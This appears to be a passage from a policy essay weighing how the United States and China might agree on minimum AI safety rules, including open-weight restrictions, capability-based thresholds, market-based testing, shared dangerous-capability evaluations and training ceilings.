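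Each government would have to decide what counts as "substantial help", which could revive the old dispute. A uniform rule on open weights would burden China more, because its companies depend on open models to win users abroad. If the rule applied to China a few years later, criminals in any country could download a dangerous Chinese model in the meantime. American politicians would have a stronger objection to that delay than the Senate had to China's lighter climate duties.

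Chinese commentators are suspicious of American plans for restraint. When the heads of three American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. A foreign ministry spokesman says in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. A minimum that American officials wrote and Chinese officials merely accepted would probably not last.

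The choice of measure could make agreement easier. A threshold based on training operations would affect whoever has the most chips, for now American developers, while one based on parameters would affect several Chinese models. The rule could instead apply to any model that showed a certain dangerous ability in agreed tests. It would then bind each developer when it reached that point, usually the leader first. A country that was behind could accept this rule without being held in that position, as it would be under a ceiling on training.

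Governments could also apply the minimum by market instead of by nationality, as the aviation agreement does with routes. Each government would test every model that companies offered in its territory, so domestic and foreign developers would face the same delay. This would work for models that companies run on their own servers, but it would do little about open models, because people can download them from another country.

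The United States could also share the burden by giving Chinese laboratories its tests for dangerous capabilities, or by paying for joint research on safeguards that still work after someone modifies an open model. Officials would have to withhold the tests that would reveal too much about how to build weapons. Sharing the rest would cost little and would also protect Americans, since the models being tested are available to anyone.

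A ceiling on training is different, because a government that accepts it may have to give up a model its companies already know how to build. MIRI's limit would be the same for both countries, but American developers would lose more under it today. A higher limit, set just above the best American models, would let China catch up to them but not pass them. The two governments would then argue, as they did after Kyoto, over which country a common limit was meant to hold back.
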